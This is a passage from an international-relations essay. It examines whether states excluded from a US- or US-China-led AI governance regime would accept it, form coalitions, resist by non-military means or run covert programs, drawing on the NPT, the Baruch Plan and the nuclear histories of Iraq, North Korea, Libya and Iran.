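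Patell and Guest cite the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as an example of an automatic penalty. Under it, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned in September. Russia and China declared the step invalid. A penalty can take effect on paper without a vote, but governments still have to carry it out, so a mechanism inside the hardware would be more convincing.

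Any of these promises would be hard to check. Outsiders would need to know that the founders had no secret models and had not retrained the declared ones, and retraining takes little effort once someone has a model's parameters. The founders' cyber weapons would also be hard to inspect because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues observe, they depend on secrecy for almost all their value.

Patell and Guest concede that in the worst case, where rivals are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to crush them with it, the mechanisms would probably not reassure them completely. Real governments are less certain, so smaller steps might be enough to keep them from attacking. The founders of a regime would therefore face a tradeoff, because convincing outsiders of the founders' superiority would discourage resistance but also make outsiders harder to reassure.

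### What could the founders offer?

A government that feels reassured has less reason to resist, but it may still see no reason to join. The best-known bargain that offers states benefits for accepting limits on their weapons is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. It recognizes only five states as nuclear powers, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from all parties, including the nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

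Several writers have designed AI versions. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would let only countries whose AI regulation had passed an international check import the most advanced chips. He argues that this would be easier to enforce than nuclear export controls because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each sensitive nuclear item has 6 to 59. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes that a group of American allies build AGI together and invite other countries to buy in. The table compares these offers with those in the MIRI draft and Plan A.

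| Arrangement | What an outsider would get | What it would give up | What it would face if it refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks | Nuclear weapons, and secrecy about its nuclear material | Restrictions on nuclear trade |
| Secure Chips Agreement | The right to import advanced chips | Freedom to regulate frontier AI as it likes | No advanced chips |
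| MIRI draft | Use of the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and help with costs | Training above the limits, unmonitored clusters and banned research | No chips, bans on its AI services, sanctions and possibly attacks |
| Plan A | Published training methods and a chance to catch up with the leaders | Secret research and any attempt to pass the common limit | American and Chinese control of new chips |
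| Shared AGI project | Returns on the money it invests | All frontier training outside the project | No share in the project |

The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants its offer to grow more attractive with time. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so the stock of a country that stayed outside would shrink while members kept their access. The team also expects the founders to pay for most of the monitoring in the early years, when it costs most, because small countries would otherwise hesitate to join. But the coalition would still control the supervised computing power, so a country that ran its hospitals on it would be more exposed to pressure from the United States and China, even though it would be safer from an AI catastrophe.

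Plan A offers more. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says that other countries should be able to catch up to the frontier, and that slower progress and published research would let them. By the late 2030s in the scenario, companies in several countries have reached the level at which the founders paused. A middle power would then give up only the chance to exceed a limit that also bound the United States and China. If the founders kept this promise, they would answer much of Gilpin's complaint that the rules freeze the ranking of states.

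Some of these countries might host new data centers under the plan, but they could lose them in a quarrel between Washington and Beijing. The plan is meant to return everyone to roughly where they started if the deal collapses, so the new data centers would not survive a collapse.

Critics doubt that the founders would share so much. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that each country's bargaining power would decide disputes, and small countries have little. A commenter on the essay adds that any plan to spread power has an otherwise identical alternative in which the founders keep it, and that rational founders would choose that alternative. Kokotajlo replies to the essay that even a loosely structured deal improves on the present race and that he would welcome a better decision procedure. That is a fair answer for someone comparing Plan A with no plan, but it does not assure Indonesia's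 government that it would receive what the scenario describes.

Other states may not want the benefits if they come with supervision. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, by Friedman, argues that Chinese leaders might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in a consortium that exposed their research and constrained their military. France and India, which both built nuclear weapons rather than rely on others, could reason the same way. For such states, a larger share of computing power would be a poor substitute for independence. Schweller's account of bandwagoning for gain suggests that a seat with real authority might still tempt them.

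The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some reason to think that sharing benefits would bring outsiders in. Almost every country joined, including many that could have built a bomb. But access to civilian nuclear technology was only part of the reason they joined. West Germany and Japan also had American protection, and a country can run nuclear power stations without building warheads. Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI, because a model that designs medicines may also help to design weapons. The founders would be asking outsiders to give up something with far more civilian value than the bomb, and would have to offer them more in return.

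The nuclear powers have a mixed record of keeping their side of the bargain. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now, but none of the five powers has disarmed. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory after Russia, Britain and the United States promised in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. A government considering an AI bargain would probably give that case more weight than any treaty clause.

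### The Baruch Plan

US officials also tried to stop a nuclear arms race before a second country had the weapon. In March 1946 the State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written largely by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers. They thought inspectors could not reliably police countries that ran their own uranium plants. They proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, operate every dangerous plant itself and license safer uses. The report proposed no punishments, but the authority would spread its plants among many countries so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would know at once and have time to respond.

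Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. He kept the authority but added swift punishment for violators, and he insisted that the permanent members of the Security Council should not be able to veto it. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the commission. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge, but only after the system of control was working.

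Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. All states would first sign a ban on atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, while talks on control continued. The Security Council would keep its veto. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so American officials saw this as a request to disarm in exchange for a signature.

The Soviet government had several reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. During the transition it would have had to open its territory and give up control of its uranium while the Americans still had their bombs. Inspectors would have learned where its factories were and how weak the war had left it. The authority would also have decided where Soviet reactors could be built, and Moscow expected countries friendly to the United States to run it, since they held a large majority in the United Nations. The veto, which the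 Soviet Union had secured only a year earlier, was its main protection against that majority. The United States also conducted two atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks.

Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of the year. On December 30 the commission approved a report based on his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed the majority plan in the Security Council. On August 29, 1949, it tested a plutonium bomb closely modeled on the American design, which Soviet spies had obtained. The CIA had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

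### Could better terms have won Soviet consent?

Some of Baruch's contemporaries thought his additions ruined whatever chance the plan had. Dean Acheson, the senior diplomat who had overseen the original report, believed the language about punishment added nothing and would almost certainly make the Soviet Union refuse. Punishing a great power would mean war whether or not the Security Council voted for it, so giving up the veto would have humiliated Moscow without making anyone safer.

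The United States also had other options. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had suggested approaching Moscow directly and offering to stop work on the bomb if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained to Truman in July 1946 that the United States was asking others to reveal their secrets while it kept its own. Moscow made a small concession in June 1947, when it proposed regular international inspections of atomic facilities, but it would not accept international ownership or give up the veto.

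Other historians think no terms would have worked. Stalin set up a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch spoke. The first Soviet reactor started up on December 25, 1946, five days before the vote in New York. David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had been more open with him during the war. The Americans could have conceded little in any case. In August 1946 Congress barred the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb, and it would hardly have approved softer terms for Stalin.

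The second reading is better supported, because we know what Stalin did and can only guess what he would have accepted. It does not show that every Soviet government would have refused. The Soviet Union accepted limits when it could bargain as an equal. It helped write the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, once it had a large arsenal, and in 1987 it agreed to let American inspectors into its missile sites.

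Under a bloc regime, China would be in much the same position as the Soviet Union was. It is behind but has the means to catch up, its rival's friends would hold the majority, and the rival would keep its best systems until the controls worked. The Soviet example suggests China would refuse and build faster. A joint regime avoids this by making China a founder, and the MIRI draft improves on Baruch's sequence by limiting both founders from the start. But for Russia, the draft is harsher than Baruch's plan in one respect. Baruch wanted to end the great powers' veto over punishment, but they would still have voted on it. The draft would let any single member attack without a vote.

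Russia would also have fewer alternatives than Stalin had. Stalin had uranium, captured German specialists and a stolen design, and his scientists built the bomb in four years. Russia cannot make advanced AI chips and would have to smuggle them or wait for training methods that need very few. It might accept terms that Stalin would have refused, particularly if the founders made the offer before it found another way to get what it wanted.

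## Could the excluded states combine against it?

Some governments would reject even a generous offer, and they would then have to resist either alone or together. The states outside a joint regime could together hold more than half of the world's output and usable nuclear warheads, but they would have little AI hardware, and many of them distrust one another. They could probably obstruct the regime in several ways without forming an alliance. A bloc regime would face more coherent opposition because China could lead it. We have estimates of what these states hold today, but we can only infer how they would use it.

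### What they would have between them

How much is left outside a regime depends on who joins. For a joint regime, the table shows both extremes, with either only the United States and China taking part or every country except Russia. For an American-led bloc regime, the assumption is that every country joins except China, or except China and Russia.

| Share left outside | Joint regime of the two founders alone | Joint regime without Russia | Bloc regime without China | Bloc regime without China and Russia |
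|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute, by location | About 18% | Very little | About 10% | About 10% |
| Advanced chip production | Most of it, through TSMC in Taiwan | None | Mainly Huawei's, under 4% of Nvidia's | Mainly Huawei's, under 4% of Nvidia's |
| World output in 2026 | 58% | 2% | 17% | 19% |
| Usable nuclear warheads | 56% | 45% | 6% | 52% |

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. It also projects that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The output shares are based on International Monetary Fund projections reported by Коваленко in *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP*. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts about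 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles, including about 4,400 in Russia's and about 620 in China's. Its combined figure for Russia and the United States implies that the United States has about 3,700.

China's membership affects these numbers far more than that of any small state. If China left a joint regime that already lacked Russia, the outsiders' share of world output would rise from 2 to 19 percent, and they would gain about a tenth of the world's AI compute. The average country other than the two founders produces about 0.3 percent of world output, so it would take more than fifty of them to match China. India produces less than 4 percent. These figures use market exchange rates, which understate what China can buy at home. Statistics Times' *Projected GDP Ranking* (2026) puts China's economy $11.7 trillion ahead of the American one after adjusting for local prices. On that measure,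 China would produce about a fifth of the $222.8 trillion world total in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026).

There are two exceptions. Russia matters more than China for warheads, and Taiwan matters more than either for chips.

The 18 percent of compute outside the two leaders also overstates what other governments control. Epoch AI finds that five American companies own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, and some of their data centers are abroad. A government could seize the ones on its soil, but it would then need spare parts and replacements from the regime's members. China looks weaker when compute is counted by owner rather than by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips.

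The excluded states would gain little by waiting. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have about 15 percent of global compute, Europe 5 percent, and the rest of the world outside the United States 11 percent. The states outside a joint US-Chinese regime would then have about 16 percent, even if nobody restricted their supply. Segal says in *The AI Balance of Power* that if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, the middle powers may never catch up.

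### Why they would struggle to act together

Each excluded state would prefer that others take the risk of opposing the regime, because it would benefit from a successful coalition even if it gave no help. Past coalitions against a hegemon faced the same problem.

Suppose ten excluded states want a vote on the regime's use of force, and a coalition of at least six could win it. The vote would be worth 10 to each of the ten, whether or not it had joined the coalition, and the regime's sanctions would reduce each member's payoff by 4. If six join, each member gains 6 and each of the other four gains 10, so every state would rather be one of the four. If only three join, they lose 4 each and win nothing, so no state wants to join first.

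The regime could also break up a coalition of six by turning just one member. It could offer that member 7 to leave, or threaten it with more than 6 in extra losses if it stayed, and the remaining five would be too few to win the vote. One of the four bystanders might take its place, but the regime could then make it the same offer. Qin broke up its opponents in ancient China with separate bargains of this kind. A coalition of eight would be safer, since the regime would have to turn three members to defeat it. But each of the eight would do better to leave, because the coalition could still win without it and it would gain 10 instead of 6.

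The founders of a joint regime would have considerable leverage over other countries, because most trade heavily with one or both of them. Some also depend on a founder for their defense. Even Britain, a nuclear power, draws its submarine-launched missiles from a pool it shares with the United States, according to Kristensen and Korda.

Distrust among the excluded states would make these problems worse. Russia has about four fifths of the usable warheads outside a joint regime, so a military coalition would need Russia. But much of the outsiders' wealth is in Europe, where governments are arming against Russia. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that several European states, including Germany, want nuclear arrangements with France and Britain in addition to the American ones they already have through NATO. Europeans may well build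 a closer military group of their own, but its most likely opponent would be Russia.

A coalition led by China against a bloc regime would have similar trouble. India is developing missiles that can reach all of China, and in May 2025 it fought a brief conflict with Pakistan, China's close partner. Indian leaders might resent an American-led regime and still prefer it to a coalition that strengthened China and Pakistan. China and Russia would be the core of such a coalition, and they already cooperate without a full alliance.

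### How AI surveillance could affect a coalition

Nobody has observed a regime using advanced AI to watch for hostile coalitions, so what follows is inferred from what such systems could plausibly do.

Governments usually sound each other out in private before they commit themselves. A regime that could search intercepted messages, travel records and shipping data in every language would have a better chance of noticing these talks early. It would also learn which government was wavering and what it wanted, which would make the coalition cheaper to divide. In the example above, a regime that didn't know one member would leave for 7 might offer too little, or waste money on a member who would never leave.

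Joint work on hardware would be harder to hide than talks, because governments that pooled their chips in secret would leave traces in customs data, power use and construction. Even public records can expose hidden trade. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a pattern consistent with large-scale chip smuggling.

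The outsiders could respond by meeting in person and keeping sensitive plans off networks. This would protect a few leaders better than a project with hundreds of staff. They could also use AI to defend their communications, although their AI would probably be worse than the founders'. Surveillance would matter less if the coalition announced its joint policy publicly, with written penalties, because the regime would have less to discover. A public commitment would also make it more embarrassing for a member to leave.

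### A coalition of middle powers against superintelligence

Amadori and colleagues have designed an open coalition of this sort. Their paper *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that access to AI will largely determine who dominates world politics. It also argues that once AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, until the leader can overpower everyone else. A middle power that cannot compete may make the "Vassal's Wager", allying with a superpower in the hope that it will respect the middle power's sovereignty after winning. The middle power also has to hope that the superpower does not lose control of its own AI, which the middle power can do little to prevent.

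They later proposed a binding agreement among middle powers to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. It would take effect once its members represent at least 20 percent of both world output and world population. Germany, India and Japan together produce less than 12 percent of world output, so they would need several more large economies to join. India has more than a sixth of the world's people, so the population target would be much harder to meet without it.

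The members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. As a country pursued more dangerous research, they would move together through a fixed sequence:

1. tighter export controls
2. targeted sanctions
3. broad embargoes
4. complete economic isolation

In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defense. They would act together to spread any retaliation across the whole group. Amadori and colleagues hope that the United States and China would eventually join, since each could badly weaken the other by joining first.

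The 20 percent threshold addresses one of the problems in the example. If an agreement costs nothing until enough states have signed, a government can go first without risking losses for no gain. But the threshold does not prevent members from leaving later. A critic pointed out that the United States could press members one at a time and make early defection attractive, even if the coalition had promised to share the costs. The critic also doubted that economic penalties would stop a superpower whose leaders believed superintelligence was only a few years away.

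The reply accepted the first point as a gap in the proposal and suggested very heavy penalties for defectors. It added that members would ultimately need to believe deeply in the danger, including the danger that the United States or China would permanently dominate the world, because shallower motives would be easy to undermine. On the second point, it argued that economic measures might at least slow the superpowers while middle powers prepared a military deterrent.

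Penalties are a weak deterrent to leaving when the coalition is only just large enough to work. If one departure makes it fail, the remaining members have to punish a defector that a superpower is protecting, after their own project has collapsed. A stronger reason to stay is the belief that superintelligence would destroy one's country. A government that believed this would not leave in exchange for a trade deal, but few governments have yet said that they do.

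This coalition would not necessarily oppose an AI-enforced regime. Amadori and colleagues propose that members adopt a verification system such as the one in the MIRI draft. If the United States and China limited their own AI as that draft requires, the middle powers would have what they wanted and good reason to support the two founders. They would balance against the founders if the founders cheated or raised the limits before other states thought it safe. They would also object to a bloc regime that stopped China while American companies continued toward superintelligence. The coalition would not help a government that wanted to be free to build frontier AI.

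### Giving every participant a way to stop the others

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, proposed in 2026, would give smaller states a direct means of enforcement. Most frontier computing power would go into a few secure facilities under an international organization. That organization and every participating state could monitor the work there and halt dangerous projects, using means that range from collective off-switches to, in extreme cases, unilateral intervention. The strategy extends mutual assured AI malfunction, in which great powers threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter bids for dominance. Under the proposal, France, Britain and the European Union, or any other willing countries, would start a coalition with open membership and announce in advance roughly what would provoke them to intervene.

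Under the MIRI draft, any member may use force, but few have the means to use it against the United States or China. An off-switch inside a shared facility would give a small state the same power to stop a project as a large state. Participating states would then have a real share in enforcement, so they would no longer be excluded.

The difficulty is deciding how many governments must agree before a switch works. Suppose 30 states take part and each has a 2 percent chance per year of trying to halt work without good reason, through error, blackmail or a dispute over something else. If any one of them can stop the facility, and their attempts are independent, the chance of at least one unjustified halt in a year is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45 percent. If three must act together, the chance falls to about 2 percent. But a state that alone felt threatened would then need two partners to protect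 itself, and the founders could pressure those partners.

Another problem, which Amadori and colleagues also face, is that the proposal's founders need the consent of the countries that now hold most of the chips. For the United States in particular, consenting means giving others the ability to turn off its largest advantage. A coalition of European states can threaten to intervene without this consent, but it cannot currently install the switches.

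### States that profit from staying in between

Some states would rather have two great powers compete for them than join either side. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls them "technological swing states", meaning middle powers with technical ability and room to maneuver, and compares South Korea, Singapore and India. Tran argues that because it is difficult to understand how advanced AI systems work, great powers cannot easily verify each other's capabilities or promises, so they may need a third party whose tests and certificates both will accept.

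Tran describes three strategies for swing states. A state may delay its commitments to keep access to both American and Chinese technology. It may align with one power on some issues and with the other on the rest. It may also help translate between the two powers' competing rules, and so influence the standards that others adopt.

A bloc regime would make non-alignment more valuable at first, since both sides would want the swing states' chips, markets and votes. India or Singapore would then have a reason not to join a coalition against the regime, because choosing a side would weaken its bargaining power. But the regime would also want to know where every large cluster of chips was, and it could deny chips to anyone who kept supplying its rival. Tran already finds non-alignment hard to sustain because states are deeply tied into global trade, technology and finance.

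A joint regime would remove much of the competition these states depend on. They might still find work as neutral inspectors, since Washington and Beijing would have reason to doubt each other's reports. A country in this role would have some influence over the founders, but also an interest in preserving the regime.

### Resistance short of force

Most excluded states would probably start with soft balancing and other methods that do not require an army. Several of these methods depend on states that the regime would need as members.

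Control over supplies is the clearest case. Chatham House recommends that middle powers with industrial strengths gain leverage by becoming indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain. The Netherlands and Taiwan already are. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate the market for the memory used in AI chips. MIRI considers Taiwan and the Netherlands necessary to its agreement, so their leverage is greatest before they sign. Scher and colleagues would allow states with particular leverage over AI to have a place on the Executive Council, which would be a natural request in return for signing.

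These states could threaten the regime much more by selling to outsiders than by cutting off the founders. If ASML stopped delivering its machines, the founders' economies would suffer, but a regime meant to limit AI chips could still largely serve its purpose, which sales to outsiders would undermine. The same would be true of Korean memory under a bloc regime. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could fall to about 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 without access to foreign memory, so South Korea might help China's AI program more by selling it memory than Russia could by signing an alliance.

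China could withhold supplies of its own from a bloc. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) counts China's control over critical nodes among its strengths in AI competition. In April 2025 China began to require export licenses for several rare-earth metals, and some foreign carmakers soon had to stop production because they lacked magnets. A longer contest would hurt China too, since Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Under a joint regime, China would be a founder, and the states still excluded would have no comparable leverage.

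Any state can refuse inspections without help from the regime's members, and refusals are more effective when many states refuse. If the only country with a secret program is also the only one to refuse, its refusal exposes it. If 49 innocent countries refuse as well, and inspectors know nothing else, each of the 50 has only a 2 percent chance of being the violator. The regime would then have to watch all of them by other means. MIRI acknowledges that even harmless non-members are expensive to monitor. It proposes denying them chips, which would work on countries that want an AI industry but have little effect on those that don't.

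Firms could add to the resistance even if governments don't coordinate. MIRI expects companies outside the agreement to undercut those that pay to comply, which would lead firms in undecided countries to lobby against joining. Its draft agreement would let members ban AI services from non-members. This would protect members' markets, but outsiders could still trade with one another.

Rival institutions would be harder to build. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cites CERN and Airbus as precedents for a joint project among middle powers, and suggests that they could specialize in reliable AI for industries where mistakes are unacceptable. Forethought doubts that middle powers could catch up at the frontier, and recommends that they invest in factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors and keep any nuclear second-strike force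 they have. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also identifies physical and industrial AI as their best opportunity. Factories and robots are a safer basis for resistance than a shared frontier model, because the model would need chips from the regime's members and would probably violate the regime's limits.

A rival body led by China would be more capable. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. Under a bloc regime, China could use such a body to offer outsiders models and computing power. It would have less reason to do so if it were a founder of the regime.

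Small states' main resource is their votes. Unlike Russia, they have no veto in the Security Council, but in the General Assembly they could condemn a strike or ask the International Court of Justice whether it was legal. Neither the condemnation nor the court's opinion would bind the founders. In a similar effort in July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. States can also use their votes to block agreement. SIPRI reports that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without a final document, but the treaty and its inspections remain in force.

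Votes against an AI-enforced regime would hurt it more if they changed minds inside its member states. Its founders would need foreign airfields for some strikes, and other countries' inspectors and customs officers for most of the daily work. A parliament that thought a strike was illegal could deny the use of its country's airfields, much as Turkey's parliament refused to let American ground troops deploy there in 2003.

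## Would excluded states turn to secret AI programs?

A government that found no allies against an AI-enforced regime could still try on its own to build forbidden AI. Nobody has run a covert program against such a regime, so the best evidence comes from states that sought nuclear weapons while stronger powers tried to stop them. Few states did, and most that did had dangerous enemies, no reliable protector and little to lose from sanctions. Force and sanctions ended some of these programs, delayed others, and in at least one case probably made the government more determined. An AI regime could control the supply of chips more tightly than anyone has controlled uranium, but it would also have to stop the spread of finished AI models, which are easy to copy.

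### Weak states without a protector

In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro agrees with Wohlforth that a world with one great power has no great-power wars, but he denies that such a world is peaceful. He classes other states as major powers if they can deter the dominant one, and he includes every other nuclear-armed state in this group. The rest are minor powers, whose survival depends on the dominant state's goodwill.

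Most minor powers give the dominant state what it wants, but Monteiro focuses on the few that refuse. They often have an old quarrel with one of the dominant state's regional allies, or they value the existing order so little that they will take large risks to change it, as Japan did in 1941. Such a state cannot be sure the dominant power will stay restrained. In earlier periods it could have asked a rival great power for protection, but now there is none. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, said none of it would have happened if the Soviet Union had still been Iraq's patron.

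The weak state therefore has to protect itself, and nuclear weapons are the surest way to do so. The dominant power has good reason to object because a nuclear-armed state is almost immune to coercion and its neighbors may want nuclear weapons too. If the dominant power demands an end to the program, the weak state must either fight a war it would probably lose or give in and remain vulnerable. Monteiro expects preventive wars to follow, and each one gives the remaining holdouts another reason to arm quickly.

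He supports this with figures on American wars. Between 1989 and 2011 the United States fought in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and was at war for 13 of 22 years, or 59 percent of the time. Great powers spent 18 percent of their years at war between 1816 and 1945, and 16 percent during the Cold War. The war in Afghanistan weakens this comparison, because it covers 11 of the 13 years and began as a response to a terrorist attack. Of the four wars, only the 2003 invasion of Iraq was mainly about a weapons program, and that program no longer existed. The American attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 fit Monteiro's argument better than most of the wars he could cite in 2011.

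Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues (2015), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3*, discuss the longer version of the argument in Monteiro's later book. Michael Beckley objects that small states want nuclear weapons mostly because of threats from their neighbors, however many great powers there are. During the Cold War, many states with a powerful protector still considered building a bomb because they feared the protector would abandon them. Beckley also points out that no country had started a new nuclear weapons program since 1991. Syria may be an exception, because American intelligence estimated that work on the reactor Israel destroyed in 2007 began in about 2001. Even so, Monteiro's theory would suggest far more than one doubtful case in over twenty years.

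Beckley also objects that a dominant power with no great-power rival has less reason to attack small states, because their disobedience hardly matters. This objection would not apply to an AI-enforced regime, which could not ignore any state with enough chips, however small. Christopher Layne, another reviewer, agrees with Monteiro that dominant states fight weak ones, but he emphasizes temptation more. He argues that a state nobody can restrain will use force often, especially when it expects to lose little by doing so. AI that reduced what a state stood to lose from sabotaging others would add to that temptation.

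If Monteiro is right, a joint regime would give small holdouts more reason to arm themselves than a bloc regime would. Under a bloc regime they could turn to China for protection, but if the United States and China acted together, no comparable protector would be left. Russia's nuclear weapons already guarantee its survival by Monteiro's standard, but if the regime's AI could find its missiles, Russia would lose that guarantee and have the same reasons as a minor power to look for a new one. Like Waltz's theory, Monteiro's would fit an AI regime best while the founders were still building it.

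### Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran

Iraq's rivals in the 1970s were Iran, a larger neighbor, and Israel, which already had nuclear weapons. Iraq bought a research reactor called Osirak from France, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, before it started up. Iraq's weapons effort had been small and unfocused, but after the raid Saddam Hussein put far more people and money into a secret program to enrich uranium. Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991.

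Defenders of the raid reply that without it, Iraq might have had plutonium from the reactor by the time it invaded Kuwait. That is possible, but French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching the reactor, whereas outsiders knew little about the program that replaced it. Defeat in 1991, followed by years of inspections and sanctions, ended the nuclear program that the raid had failed to stop. Investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that the program had ended in 1991, though Saddam had never convinced his enemies of this.

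North Korea faced American forces in the South, and around 1990 it lost most of its Soviet support. In 1994 the United States considered bombing its plutonium reactor, but North Korean artillery could have killed a great many people in Seoul. North Korea instead agreed to freeze the reactor in return for fuel oil and new power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Monteiro thinks it had avoided that step until American strategy became more aggressive in late 2001. But the program dates from the 1960s, which fits Beckley's view. North Korea also still had a defense treaty with China, which kept sanctions from cutting off its trade completely. Diplomacy delayed the program by several years. Sanctions have since made the country poorer, but it now has dozens of warheads.

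The United States bombed Libya's capital in 1986, and the UN imposed sanctions on the country in 1992. Libya's government bought uranium enrichment equipment from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but never got much of it working. In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States and the seizure of a shipment of enrichment parts, Muammar Gaddafi announced that he would give up the nuclear program. American aircraft flew the equipment out, and the sanctions ended. In 2011 NATO bombed his forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry said that year that the disarmament bargain had been meant to prepare Libya for invasion.

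Iran's motives for its nuclear program go back to its war with Iraq in the 1980s, when Iraq attacked it with chemical weapons. Monteiro also cites the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program in 1991 and, above all, the larger American presence in the region afterward. Iran built enrichment plants, which can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material, and has always denied wanting a bomb. It accepted strict limits in a 2015 agreement, which the United States left in 2018. A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90 percent, and by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026).

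That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The two countries attacked again on February 28, 2026, and the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Heavy fighting wound down in April, but there is still no settlement.

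The visible evidence suggests that the bombing has stopped Iran from enriching uranium for well over a year. Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged sites since June 2025, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*. But the bombing also ended most inspections. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors used to visit Iranian sites almost daily and now cannot say where the 440 kilograms are, or another 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium. In the latest quarter they saw only the undamaged Bushehr power station. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan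 in 2025 but has never let them inspect it. The agency therefore cannot rule out work away from the bombed sites.

Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the IAEA inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. Military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months, and in November Iran argued that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack. The MIRI draft could provoke the same objection, because a single coalition would both inspect data centers and destroy them. A government that expected an inspection to help the coalition choose targets would have a reason to refuse even if it had nothing to hide.

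Iran has not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On November 12 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called for a debate on withdrawal and on defense doctrine. Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* quotes a foreign ministry spokesman as saying later that month that nobody had told the ministry of a decision to withdraw. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports that parliament is ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly if the leadership wants one.

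A government outside an AI regime would notice that nobody has attacked North Korea since it built a bomb, that Gaddafi gave up his nuclear program and later fell from power, and that Iran stopped short of a bomb and was bombed twice. These cases do not prove that finishing a weapon is the safest course. North Korea could threaten Seoul before it had a bomb, and Gaddafi might have survived if his own people had not risen against him. But governments often learn from a few striking examples, and these suggest that finishing a weapon is safer than stopping short or giving up the program.

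### The states that never started

These countries are famous because their programs went far enough to cause a crisis, so they may not show what most governments would do. Attacks are rare even on known programs. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars already under way. According to the political science website Good Authority, the only peacetime strikes before 2025 were Israel's on Iraq and Syria.

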